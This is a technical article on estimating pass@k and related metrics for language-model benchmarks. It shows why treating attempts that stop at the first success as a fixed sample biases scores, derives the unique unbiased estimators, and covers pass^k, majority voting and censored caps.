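# Pass@k when sampling stops at the first correct answer: bias, cost and correct estimators

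## What pass@k measures and how a fixed number of attempts estimates it

Pass@k is the probability that a language model, or another AI system whose output varies between runs, solves a given problem at least once in k independent attempts. On a benchmark, which is a set of test problems, pass@k is the average of these probabilities. It suits tasks where a machine can check the answer, such as writing programs that must pass tests, solving mathematics problems with known answers, and writing formal proofs. Measuring it takes many attempts per problem and every attempt costs money, so evaluators often stop working on a problem after the first success. The effect of stopping early is easier to understand after the ordinary case, where the evaluator chooses the number of attempts in advance.

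### One problem and many problems

An attempt is one independent sample from the model on one problem, which a grader marks correct or incorrect. The grader may be a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or another model. Write p for the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds, and q = 1 − p for the chance that it fails. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, spell out the step from p to pass@k. The only way to miss in k attempts is to fail k times. If the attempts are independent and p stays constant, that has probability q × q × … × q, so for one problem

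pass@k = 1 − q^k.

Independence means that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Constant p means that the model, the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a sampling temperature (which controls randomness) of 0.2, and best on pass@100 at 0.8. So p depends on the sampling settings as well as the model and the problem.

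An attempt is one complete submission, however many test cases it is run on. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that count each test case in a submission as a separate attempt. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is one failed attempt, not eight successes out of ten.

For a benchmark, pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex, their language model trained on code, solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives pass@10 of almost 1 for the easiest, 0.845 for the middle one and 0.049 for the hardest, which averages to 0.631. Averaging the three values of p first (0.358) and then applying the formula wrongly gives 0.988. The hardest problem is still unlikely to be solved in ten attempts, however high p is on the others. Schaeffer and colleagues use this effect to explain the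 shape of whole benchmark curves. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with k, but a small fraction of problems with tiny p makes the average improve much more slowly.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, as if someone who knew the tests picked which one to submit. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, it was correct for 44.5% of problems.

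### Where the metric came from and what people use it for

The usual citation for the idea is *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that turns line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs. Its metric, "success rate at B", is the fraction of test examples for which the system produces an accepted program within B trials. The best method reached 44.7% at B = 100. The system tried candidate programs in descending order of estimated probability and stopped when one passed the public tests or it had used all B trials. To be accepted, a program also had to pass hidden tests. This precursor of pass@k therefore already stopped at the first apparent success, but its trials came from a ranked list and were not independent samples with a single success probability p.

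Chen and colleagues reformulated pass@k for independent samples. They released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, made 200 attempts at each, and reported pass@k for k up to 100. Most of the field still uses their estimator. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the default pass@k calculation in verl, a library for training language models.

In 2025 and 2026, the main debate using pass@k has been about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training and found that pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The interpretation was that training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but had narrowed the set it could solve at all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can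 Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses full pass@k curves to argue that a different training scheme can widen that set. Pass@1 alone can't settle whether training widens or narrows it.

Large k also matters in safety work because an attacker can keep trying. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) forecasts success rates at up to 10,000 attempts for mathematics, coding and prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses pass@k as the training objective.

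### The standard estimator

An evaluator doesn't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from results. In a fixed-sample run, the model makes the same preset number of attempts, n, at every problem, whatever the results. Let c be the number of successes on one problem.

With n = k there is an obvious estimate, which is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. With n above k there is more information to use. Pick any k of the n attempts and check whether that group contains a success. Do this for every possible group and report the share that do. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n, k) groups, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

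1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the standard estimator of Chen and colleagues. For n = 10 attempts, c = 2 successes and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three. Of these, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 64/120, or 0.533.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated runs equals the true value. Walder and Karkhanis prove this directly from the groups. A group chosen before looking at any results, say attempts 2, 5 and 9, consists of three independent attempts with success chance p, so it contains a success with probability 1 − q^3. Likewise, every group of k attempts contains a success with probability 1 − q^k. The estimator averages the results of all the groups, so its expected value is also 1 − q^k. The groups overlap, which makes their results correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average.

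Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The number of successes c in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. They weight the share of k-attempt subsets that contain only failures, C(n − i, k)/C(n, k), by the binomial probability of i successes and sum over i, which gives q^k. Both proofs assume that n is fixed before the first attempt.

The pass@k formula does not depend on the order of results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore separately reports success@k, which measures whether a correct answer appears within the first k samples, and treats it as a measure of efficiency. For independent attempts with constant p, pass@k and success@k have the same expected value, so any gap between them is noise.

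The factorials in C(n, k) get very large, so implementations compute the all-failure share as an equivalent product, (1 − k/i) multiplied over i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 − 3/9)(1 − 3/10) = 0.467, and 1 − 0.467 = 0.533, as before. By convention, implementations return 1 when n − c is below k, because with fewer than k failures, every group of k must include a success. This is correct when n is at least k. But with n = 2, c = 0 and k = 3, n − c is 2, so the function returns 1 even though no attempt succeeded. A careful implementation should reject n below k before applying this rule.

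### Why the obvious shortcut comes out low

Substituting c/n for p in the definition of pass@k gives the estimator 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is biased low for k > 1. For k = 1, it equals the standard estimator, c/n.

The plug-in formula corresponds to drawing k attempts from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. The standard estimator draws without replacement. In the running example, the chance of three failures is (8/10)(8/10)(8/10) = 0.512 with replacement and (8/10)(7/9)(6/8) = 0.467 without, so the plug-in estimate is lower. The same is true for any c from 1 to n − 1, and the two estimates agree when c is 0 or n. Since the standard estimator is unbiased and the plug-in estimate is never above it and sometimes below it, the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

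Here are both estimators for n = 10, k = 3 and a true p of 0.2, which makes pass@3 equal to 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488.

| Successes c | Chance of this c | Standard estimator | Plug-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.533 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.917 | 0.875 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 0.967 to 1 | 0.936 to 1 |
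| Average | | 0.488 | 0.451 |

Over all possible runs, the standard estimator averages 0.488 and the plug-in averages 0.451. In the row for c = 2, the plug-in is exactly right and the standard estimator is too high, but that row alone doesn't favour the plug-in, because an evaluator can't choose c.

The shortfall of under four points is less of a problem than its dependence on n. Chen and colleagues note that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k, and that results can seem to improve just because someone drew more samples. Different values of n are common in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models behind a paid interface. Suppose two models both have p = 0.05 on some problem, so that pass@10 is 0.401 for each. With the plug-in formula, the model sampled 20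 times would score 0.336 on average and the model sampled 200 times would score 0.394, a difference of nearly six points. With the standard estimator, both would average 0.401.

The problem with the plug-in is its downward bias, not its variance. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reports the same bias for the average of pass@1 through pass@k. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rejects the plug-in for "excessive variance", but in the table above its variance is slightly lower than the standard estimator's (0.056 against 0.062). Chen and colleagues also say that the unbiased estimator may start with slightly higher variance.

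*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) extends pass@k to a portfolio of k coding agents that each get one run. It estimates the chance that all of them fail by multiplying the agents' observed failure shares. This estimate is unbiased because each share comes from a separate, independent batch of runs, whereas the plug-in estimate is biased because it raises one noisy share to a power.

### Fewer than k attempts

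If the budget allows only n = 5 attempts, no unbiased estimator of pass@10 exists unless the evaluator assumes something more about p. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a classical theorem that they credit to Kolmogorov. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper about a different measurement problem, gives a short proof and credits Halmos.

Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts and computes an estimate from the results by any rule. A particular sequence of results with c successes has probability p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c). The expected value of the estimate is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the estimate for that sequence, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. For the estimator to be unbiased, the two polynomials must be equal at every p between 0 and 1. Polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical and have the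 same degree, so n must be at least k.

One attempt is not enough for an unbiased estimate of pass@2. An estimator based on one attempt can only assign one number to a failure and another to a success, so its average is linear in p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. For its average to be correct at p = 0 and p = 1, it must assign 0 to a failure and 1 to a success. Its average is then p, which gives 0.5 at p = 0.5, while the true pass@2 is 0.75.

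Estimating pass@k for k larger than n therefore requires an added assumption. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the values of p across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and fit it to the observed counts. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of beta distributions, but still recommend the standard estimator when n is at least k.

### Why evaluators draw more than k

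*Beyond Pass@k* lists a reasonably large n among the assumptions behind the standard estimator. That is slightly too strong, since the estimator is unbiased even when n = k. A larger n makes it less noisy.

At n = k the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1. With p = 0.2 and k = 3, its standard deviation is 0.50 at n = 3 and 0.25 at n = 10. For large n, Walder and Karkhanis give the variance as approximately k² × p × q^(2k − 1) / n, so it falls in proportion to 1/n. Their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.24 at n = 10, close to the 0.25 above. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise further, but a competition mathematics set may have only 30 problems.

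Rules of thumb set n, the number of attempts per problem, to a small multiple of k. Li and colleagues set n to at least 2k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) used 32 attempts for k up to 16 and 128 attempts for k up to 32, calculated the worst-case margin of error, and concluded that 2k to 4k attempts are stable enough. At k = 100, even 2k means 200 attempts per problem, and on easy problems nearly all of them only confirm what the first few showed.

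### Stopping at the first success

An early-stopped run stops sampling a problem at its first success, or after a maximum number of attempts called the cap, written m. This is one of the simplest stopping rules, a stopping rule being a rule for deciding from the results so far whether to make another attempt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) deals with rules that stop once an estimate looks precise enough, and warns that a string of failures can end the sampling before a rare success appears. A run that stops only on success avoids that danger until it reaches the cap.

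Three symbols describe such a run. T is the number of the attempt that would first succeed if sampling had no limit. N is the number of attempts made, which is the smaller of T and m. S is 1 if the run solved the problem and 0 otherwise. Here is a log of five problems with m = 6.

| Problem | Results in order | T | N | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | wrong, wrong, correct | 3 | 3 | 1 |
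| C | wrong six times | unknown, above 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | wrong, correct | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E | wrong five times, correct | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The run used 18 attempts, whereas a fixed-sample run with n = 6 would have used 30. Problems C and E both have N = 6, so N alone does not show whether the model solved the problem. That requires S, which does not record the number of attempts.

The log gives a number of attempts and a number of successes for each problem, the same kinds of counts that the standard estimator takes. For problem B, entering n = 3, c = 1 and k = 2 gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. But in a fixed-sample run n is constant and c can be anything from 0 to n, while in this log N depends on the results, S is never more than 1, and only the last attempt can be a success. The proof with the groups fixes attempts 2, 5 and 9 before seeing any results, and in an early-stopped run attempt 2 exists only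 if attempt 1 failed. The proof therefore no longer applies, and some of the estimates are biased. This leaves open when, if ever, an evaluator may use N and S as if they were n and c.

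## What a run that stops at the first success can estimate without bias

For each problem, an early-stopped run with cap m can end in m + 1 ways: with a first success on attempt 1, on attempt 2 and so on up to m, or with no success at all. A first success on attempt t takes t − 1 failures and then a success, so it has probability

p × q^(t − 1), for t = 1, 2, …, m,

and the run reaches the cap without a success with probability q^m. This is a geometric distribution with everything beyond m lumped together. The same distribution turns up in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), where the count is the number of responses a language model gives until the first unsafe one.

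With p = 0.2 and m = 6, the probabilities that the first success comes on samples 1 to 6 are 0.200, 0.160, 0.128, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066, and the probability of no success is 0.262.

N and S together determine the whole sequence of grades. If a problem has N = 4 and S = 1, its grades must be wrong, wrong, wrong, correct. So an estimator for one problem assigns a number to each of the m + 1 ways the run can end.

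### Counting the problems solved by attempt j

Adding up the chances of a first success on attempts 1 to j gives p + pq + … + pq^(j − 1) = 1 − q^j, which is pass@j. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, write pass@t as the probability that T is at most t, which is the same identity. A simple estimator therefore scores a problem 1 if the model solved it on or before attempt j, and 0 otherwise. The log always contains enough to compute this score for any j up to m, and the average score over repeated runs is exactly 1 − q^j. With p = 0.2 and j = 3, that average is 0.200 + 0.160 + 0.128 = 0.488, the same pass@3 as before.

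The variance is q^j × (1 − q^j), the same as in a fixed-sample run of j attempts. To see why, suppose an evaluator makes all m attempts and then deletes everything after the first success. The deletion can't change whether the first j attempts included a success, so the estimate is the same every time with or without it.

Stopping at the first success therefore doesn't change the score if the evaluator reports pass@m. In *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025), the model gave five responses for each hardware error, and an error counted as passed if at least one response was right. Stopping at the first right response would have produced the same score from fewer responses.

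For j below m, stopping at the first success gives a pass@j estimate with a higher standard deviation than a fixed-sample run of m attempts, which can average over many groups of j. At p = 0.2, the standard deviation of the pass@3 estimate stays at 0.50 even with a cap of ten attempts, compared with 0.25 for ten fixed attempts.

Substituting N and S for n and c in the standard estimator happens to work at k = m. A solved problem has N − 1 failures, which is fewer than m, so the usual code returns 1. An unsolved problem has m failures and gets 0. At smaller k the substitution can fail. Problem B got 0.667 at k = 2, but the correct entry is 0 because its first two attempts failed.

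Repeating the count for every j gives the solved-by-attempt curve, which is the share of problems solved on or before attempt j. For the five-problem log with m = 6:

| Attempt j | First solved on attempt j | Solved by attempt j | Estimate of pass@j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | D | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | none | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | none | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
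| 6 | E | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

Problem C stays in the denominator throughout. The curve can't fall, because a solved problem stays solved. The points on the curve are correlated, since a lucky first attempt on problem A raises all six.

The problems can have different values of p. Each one contributes its own 1 − q^j on average, so the expected share solved within j samples is the benchmark's pass@j. For the three Codex problems, a run capped at ten samples per problem would solve a share of 0.631 on average, which is their true pass@10.

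The order of attempts doesn't matter either, as long as the runs use the same cap m and finish the whole benchmark. Meir and colleagues compare a policy that stays on each problem until the model solves it with one that gives every unsolved problem one attempt per round. Under those conditions, both produce logs with the same distribution. Without a cap, the first policy can get stuck on one problem. In their example, with eight problems and a budget of 120 attempts, the third problem uses up all the remaining attempts and the last five get none.

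### Why there is no other unbiased estimator

No unbiased estimator of pass@1 can use the attempts after the first, even though they contain information about p. If the model solved one problem on attempt 2 and failed a hundred times on another, both problems score 0 at j = 1, despite the clear difference between them.

An estimator assigns some number a(t) to a first success on attempt t and some number b to a run with no success. Its average is

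a(1) × p + a(2) × pq + … + a(m) × pq^(m − 1) + b × q^m.

Suppose two different estimators had the same average at every p. Subtract one from the other, and write d(1), …, d(m) and e for the differences between their assigned numbers. Then

d(1) × p + d(2) × pq + … + d(m) × pq^(m − 1) + e × q^m = 0

for every p between 0 and 1. Let q shrink towards 0. Every term except the first vanishes and p goes to 1, so d(1) must be 0. Remove that term, divide the rest by q and let q shrink again, and d(2) must be 0 as well. Repeating this eliminates every d and finally e. The two estimators were the same all along. In algebraic terms, the polynomials p, pq, …, pq^(m − 1) and q^m are linearly independent.

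When a run stops at the first success, the only unbiased estimate of pass@1 is 1 if the first attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Scoring a success on the second attempt as 1/2 instead of 0 would raise the average estimate by p(1 − p)/2, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.2, the average would rise from 0.20 to 0.28.

Pooling problems doesn't get around this. If each problem can have any p, regardless of the others, the same argument applies to each problem with the rest held fixed. Using data from one problem to improve the estimate for another requires an assumption about how their values of p are related.

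Substituting p = 1 − q in the average and collecting powers of q gives a constant term of a(1), a coefficient of a(2) − a(1) for q, a(3) − a(2) for q², and so on up to b − a(m) for q^m. We can therefore estimate any polynomial in q of degree at most m without bias by using the running totals of its coefficients as the scores a(1), …, a(m), b. For example, pass@3 is 1 − q³, with coefficients 1, 0, 0, −1. The running totals are 1, 1, 1, 0 and stay at 0 after that, so they give the solved-by-attempt-3 score again.

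By Kolmogorov's theorem, which Lengyel cites in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, n fixed attempts allow unbiased estimates of exactly the polynomials in p of degree at most n. The recipe covers exactly the same polynomials for a stopped run with cap m = n. Stopping early therefore leaves all of them possible to estimate without bias, but makes some of the estimates very poor.

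*Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) reviews a general method that counts the possible orders of successes and failures leading to each point where sampling can stop. The estimate of p is the fraction of those orders that begin with a success. With ten fixed attempts and two successes, 9 of the 45 possible orders begin with a success, which gives the familiar c/n = 0.2. When sampling stops at the first success, only one order leads to each stopping point, so there is nothing to average over, and the estimate is 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

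Girshick, Mosteller, Savage and Wolfowitz studied the uniqueness of unbiased estimators under general stopping rules in the 1940s. Lehmann and Stein (1950), in *Completeness in the Sequential Case*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions that also cover unbounded estimators. With a cap, an estimator has only m + 1 values, so it is always bounded. Lengyel gets the same result for pass@1 without a cap, where the unbiased estimate from a single record depends only on the first attempt.

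All of this requires a log that records which attempt succeeded. An evaluator who runs attempts in batches of eight and records only whether each batch contained a success could still report pass@8, but would have no unbiased estimate of pass@1. Group testing, where a laboratory tests pooled samples to estimate the rate for individuals, has the same structure. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2016) prove in *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* that no unbiased estimator of the individual rate exists under any sampling plan with a maximum length.

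### Nothing unbiased beyond the cap

The degree argument for too few fixed attempts applies here too, so no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is above m.

When m = 2, no estimator of pass@3 is unbiased for every p. At p = 1 the first attempt always succeeds, so a first-attempt success must score 1. At p = 0 the run always ends without a success, so that outcome must score 0. For the average score to equal 1 − q³, a success on attempt 2 must then score 1 + q, but q is unknown, so this score cannot be computed.

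For example, all six attempts at problem C failed. This would be certain if p were 0 and would still happen with probability 0.735 if p were 0.05, but pass@100 would be 0 in the first case and 0.994 in the second. Extrapolating the curve therefore requires an assumption about how many problems are of each kind.

### When both attempts have to succeed

Someone who deploys an agent to process refunds cares more about whether it succeeds every time than whether it can succeed once. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a problem succeed, which is p^k for independent attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits this measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for AI agents. A stopped run seems useless for estimating pass^k, since it ends at the first success.

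For k = 2 there is a way around this. The chance of two successes is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, minus the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails:

p² = p − pq.

Pass^2 equals the probability that the first attempt succeeds, p, minus the probability of a success followed by a failure, pq. A stopped run never contains a success followed by a failure, but it can contain a failure followed by a success, which has the same probability. So the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is 1 if the first success comes on the first attempt, −1 if it comes on the second and 0 otherwise. By the uniqueness proof, this is the only unbiased estimate from a stopped run. At p = 0.2, the estimate averages 0.200 − 0.160 = 0.040, which is 0.2².

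For a whole benchmark, this is twice the first point of the solved-by-attempt curve minus the second. The five-problem log gives 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. If one more problem had been solved on attempt 2, the estimated probability would be negative.

The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. At p = 0.2, its standard deviation for one problem is 0.60, compared with 0.20 for making two attempts and checking whether both succeeded. The variance is about nine times as large, so a stopped run would need about nine times as many problems for the same precision. With the required cap of two attempts, stopping early only reduces the average number of attempts per problem from 2 to 1.8.

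The estimates get much worse as k grows. Lengyel's formula for powers of p scores each problem by which attempt first succeeded. For pass^3, the scores for attempts 1 to 3 are 1, −2 and 1. For pass^8, the scores for attempts 1 to 8 are 1, −7, 21, −35, 35, −21, 7 and −1. On a benchmark of 25 problems, one problem solved on attempt 4 would lower the benchmark score by 35/25, or 140 percentage points. If a problem has p = 0.5, its true pass^8 is 0.004, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 14, which makes it too noisy to report.

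With a fixed number of attempts the calculation is easy. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. The estimate of pass^k for c successes is C(c, k)/C(8, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Like pass@k, it assumes independent attempts with a constant p. These are the results, in percent, for the 25 tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated employee:

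| Model | Solved at least once in 8 | Average success rate | pass^2 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 88 | 36.5 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76 | 36.5 | 20.3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56 | 42.5 | 36.3 | 20 |

The ranking by pass@8 is the reverse of the ranking by pass^8. If Rupawalla had stopped each task at its first success, the pass@8 column would be the same, but the pass^8 column could not be recovered. The order of the models shouldn't be given much weight, because there were only 25 tasks and the differences in average success rate were statistically inconclusive. But the example shows that a high pass@8 is not evidence of reliability.

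The same gap appears on a larger benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. A run with a cap of 20 that stopped at the first success would have produced the same 89.35%. The only unbiased estimate of pass^20 from that run would give some problems a score of 92,378, or C(19, 9).

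### Average scores and majority votes

Many evaluations report the average success rate over all attempts as their pass@1. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs three full trials per task and reports the share of tasks with at least one success, the average success rate and the share of tasks with three successes. If the trials had stopped at the first success, the share with at least one success would be the same. An unbiased estimate of the average success rate would have to use only the first trial of each task, and its variance for each task would be three times as large.

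Only tasks whose first trial failed would have a second or third trial. Including these later trials in an ordinary average would count failures on hard tasks several times. To reduce the noise in an average success rate, an evaluator needs to run attempts regardless of earlier results.

Partial credit is a small exception. Suppose a grader gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, and sampling stops at the first full mark. The estimate is 1 if the first attempt gets full marks, and otherwise the average score of all the failed attempts on that problem. This is unbiased for the expected score of one attempt, provided that the scores of failed attempts are independent of how many there are. For example, if p = 0.2 and failed attempts score 0.25 on average, the expected value of the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The estimate is less noisy than the first attempt's score because it uses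 the extra failures to measure the average failed score, but those failures still can't help estimate the failure rate without bias.

Majority voting, where the evaluator draws several answers and submits the most common one, has the same problem as pass^k. With three answers and a rule that at least two must be correct, the probability of success is 3p² − 2p³. The recipe gives scores of 1, 1 and −2 for a first success on attempts 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.2 they average 0.200 + 0.160 − 0.256 = 0.104, which is correct, but counting a problem solved on attempt 3 as minus two wins makes no sense as a way to score a vote. The log never contains two correct answers to the same problem, so it can't be used to replay a vote that the correct answer wins.

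### Caps that differ between problems

Sometimes the problems in a log have different caps because a machine crashed halfway through, the money ran out in the middle of a round, or someone merged two runs with different settings. If a problem reached a cap of two without a success, its result at attempt 4 is unknown, and statisticians call the observation censored.

Counting the censored problems as unsolved at attempt 4 makes pass@4 too low, because the model would have solved some of them. Dropping them makes it too high, because problems with a cap of two then stay in only if the model solved them. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that, with lifetimes, treating a censored case as a death underestimates survival, and dropping it discards the time it is known to have survived.

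A safe option is to use only the problems whose cap was at least four, solved or not. This is unbiased if the caps are unrelated to difficulty, but it ignores the results of attempts 1 and 2 on the other problems. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses those attempts too. For each attempt number up to j, it takes the problems that received that attempt and calculates the share still unsolved afterwards. The product of these shares estimates the chance that a problem is still unsolved after j attempts, and 1 minus the product estimates pass@j.

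In an example with 320 problems, half have p = 0.5 and the other half are impossible, so the true pass@4 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^4) = 0.469. A coin flip for each problem sets its cap at two or four samples. To keep noise out of the example, every count equals its expected value, so each cap applies to 160 problems, 80 of each kind.

| Attempt | Problems that received it | First solved on it | Share still unsolved | Running product |
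| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 320 | 80 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 240 | 40 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 90 | 5 | 0.944 | 0.531 |

Between attempts 2 and 3, 40 problems leave because the model solved them and 100 because they reached their cap. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469, which is correct. Counting the 100 censored problems as unsolved would give 135/320 = 0.422, and dropping them would give 135/220 = 0.614.

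The method doesn't assume that all problems have the same p. In the table, the share solved on each attempt falls from 25% to about 6% as the easy problems are solved and drop out. If every problem has the same cap, the factors cancel and the result is the ordinary solved-by-attempt curve. For the five-problem log, the product is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.2, which gives 0.8 solved by attempt 6. If the problems are random draws from a larger pool, the estimate's only bias comes from runs in which every unsolved problem reaches its cap before attempt j, and these are rare when many problems have long caps. The estimate ends at the longest cap because no problem has data beyond it.

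The important condition is that the caps are unrelated to difficulty, and the surest way to meet it is to randomise them. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) do this for the related problem of predicting how many interactions an agent will need to finish a task. Their caps may depend on what is known about the task beforehand, but given that information, they use a random draw with known probabilities to decide how long to continue. They weight each observed result by the inverse of its chance of being observed, so a result with a one-in-four chance counts four times. Plain Kaplan-Meier has no such weights and needs caps that are unrelated to difficulty across the whole benchmark. A limit on tokens or running time usually violates this condition, because hard problems tend to reach the limit after fewer attempts.

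## How success rates go wrong when stopped attempts are treated as a fixed sample

A log of stopped attempts contains the counts that evaluation code takes as input, so the code runs and prints a plausible score. Evaluators can go wrong by averaging per-problem success rates, entering N and S into the standard estimator, or dividing total successes by total attempts.

In the five-problem log, the unbiased estimate of pass@1 is 0.2, because the model solved only problem A on its first attempt. Averaging S/N over the problems gives (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/6)/5 = 0.4. Dividing 4 successes by 18 attempts gives 0.22. We can't tell from one small log which method is wrong on average, so we have to compare their expected values.

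### Averaging each problem's success rate

In a fixed-sample run, c/n is an unbiased estimate of p. In a stopped run, the matching ratio S/N is 1/t when the first success comes on attempt t, and 0 when the model never solves the problem. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives the expected ratio:

p × (1 + q/2 + q²/3 + … + q^(m − 1)/m).

The first term alone gives p, the true value. The other terms are positive, so the ratio is too high on average whenever the cap is at least 2 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. For p = 0.1 and m = 10, the bracket adds up to 2.354 and the expected ratio is 0.235, more than twice the true value. With no cap, the series q + q²/2 + q³/3 + … equals ln(1/p), so the expected ratio is p × ln(1/p)/q, which at p = 0.1 is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9 = 0.256.

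| True p | Expected S/N, cap of 2 | Cap of 10 | No cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.256 |
| 0.3 | 0.405 | 0.514 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.893 | 0.893 |

The error is largest in percentage points for problems of medium difficulty (about 21 points at p = 0.3) and largest in relative terms for hard ones. With a cap of ten attempts, the estimated success rate for a very hard problem averages almost three times the true rate, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. Leaving out unsolved problems increases the error further. At p = 0.1 with the same cap, the average estimate over solved problems is 0.361.

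The score also depends on the cap. For the same model, a problem with p = 0.1 contributes 0.203 to the average with a cap of 5 and 0.251 with a cap of 20.

Two attempts at p = 0.5 show where the bias comes from. In a fixed-sample run, the four possible sequences are equally likely and have success rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. A stopped run skips the second attempt after a success, so the two sequences that start with a success both score 1 instead of averaging 0.75. The other two scores don't change, so the overall average rises to 0.625. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) defines bias as an average over all the sequences that the chosen sampling policy can generate, so the same formula can be unbiased under one policy and biased under another.

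Clinical trials have a similar problem. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) cites earlier work showing that trials tend to overestimate a treatment's effect if they may stop early because the treatment looks superior. Such a trial is more likely to stop just after a run of good luck. Similarly, an evaluator who stops at the first correct answer ends sampling on a success for every solved problem.

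Stopping early for other reasons can be much less harmful. *Knowing When to Stop* tests a rule that stops once the estimate looks precise enough. In nine settings, it ran all the planned attempts and recorded where the rule would have stopped, so the full and shortened scores came from the same data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. A precision rule can also cause some bias, because a streak of identical results makes an estimate look precise. But the streak can be either failures or successes, so some estimates will be too low and others too high.

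#### A benchmark that used this average

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* to estimate p for every question, so they could test whether a model that solves a hard question also solves an easier version of it. For open models with roughly 7 or 13 billion parameters, they made 20 attempts per question. For closed models and open models with around 70 billion parameters, they made three attempts and stopped if any was correct. Otherwise they continued until the first success or the twentieth attempt. In both cases they divided successes by attempts.

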